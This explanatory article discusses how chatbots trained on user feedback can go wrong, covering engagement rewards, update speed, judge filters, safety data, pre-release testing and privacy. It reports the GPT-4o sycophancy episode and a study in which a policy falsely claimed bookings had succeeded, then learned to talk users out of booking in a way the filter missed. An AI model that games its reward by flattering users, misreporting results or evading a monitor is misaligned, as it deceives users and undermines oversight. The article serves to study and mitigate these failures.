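Counting turns is also a poor way to tell whether a user is interested or dependent. Someone in distress who talks to a chatbot all night produces a high score, and advice to call a friend could lower it by ending the conversation. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The reward also conflicts with consistency, because a model may keep a user talking by agreeing with their latest opinion when it should stand by a correct statement it made ten turns earlier.

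Rewarding short conversations doesn't solve the problem, because people also leave when they give up. A better measure would be whether they got what they came for. *Iterative Policy Optimization* allows for outcomes such as a resolved problem or a purchase, which are known only after a later customer message. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do afterwards, including returns and cancellations, since a user can be polite but still give up without buying anything. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

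These measures take longer to collect. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a model that trains every night will have had 30 updates before a sale is final.

### Slower updates

These systems learned from feedback at very different speeds.

| Case | Feedback | When it affected the system |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' logged messages | In a later training run |
| GPT-4o update | Real users' ratings, with other rewards | At the next release |
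| Williams and colleagues | Simulated ratings | After each round of conversations |
| Kongsilp | Simulated reactions | Usually every night |
| Mall robot | Visitors' ratings or researchers' votes | After every encounter |

The GPT-4o problem occurred despite slow updates. The robot learned fastest, but it could only choose among six styles that the researchers had tried out beforehand. Limiting what can change is therefore one way to keep fast learning safe. This doesn't delay updates, but it kept the robot from learning a new fact or a better way to explain a route.

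Kongsilp's results suggest that waiting to collect more lessons before training helps only a little if the judge is poor. In one variant, the model trained only after collecting five new lessons, all weighted equally. Two of five runs still collapsed, down from three.

A short delay at the start to inspect the lessons could be more useful. Of the 20 shopping runs that relied on a judge of users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. No run had more than six lessons that night, so a person could have checked them all in a few minutes.

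### Separate judges and safety data

Developers can also have another judge veto what users approve of. Jin and colleagues' filter was essential to their results, and Kongsilp's stricter judge kept most failures out, but lessons came in more slowly. At two a day instead of 20, collecting 100 lessons takes 50 days instead of five.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training doesn't always remove the incentive for harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the filter, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In most of the situations tested, the filter also removed a large share of the conversations, so developers would need to collect more for each round.

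Mixing in ordinary safety data was less effective. Even when it made up 75% of the training examples, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. But it improved scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

### Tests before release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to its expert testers. Giving the expert testers more weight is sensible because they were the only part of the process that had given a warning, but OpenAI has not said how much time this adds.

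Skipping the tests can also waste time. OpenAI recognised the problem two days after the full release, and the rollback took about another day. A model that updated every night would have gone through two or three more updates by then, each trained on reactions to a faulty version.

Random samples of conversations are a poor test for targeted harm. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and developers would need about 2,500 conversations to expect 50 with susceptible users. Writing test cases for such users is faster, but developers have to guess who might be susceptible and to what. Long conversations add to the work, because each test for a fault that appears at turn 40 needs 39 earlier turns.

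### Privacy limits

Learning from real conversations requires keeping some record of what people said. Jin and colleagues' method also builds a description of each user from past chats. They list privacy-preserving personalization as future work, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain with less information. To protect users' privacy, the Moshi study replaced their voices with synthetic ones, which made the audio somewhat less realistic.

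Kongsilp's approach keeps the data on the user's own device. The loop fits on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a night's training for the shopping task takes one to four minutes, so keeping the data private barely slows the update. But each model learns only from its own user. If that person gives one clear verdict a day, collecting 100 takes more than three months, whereas a company that pools feedback from 100 such users collects as many in a day. Jin and colleagues' comparison of 1,268 users with ten suggests that the pooled data would also be more useful.

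Limiting what the model knows about users may also make manipulation harder, because the model has less information for deciding whom to target, but it makes the model's help less personal. The protection would be incomplete, since people reveal a good deal about themselves in a long conversation even without a stored profile.
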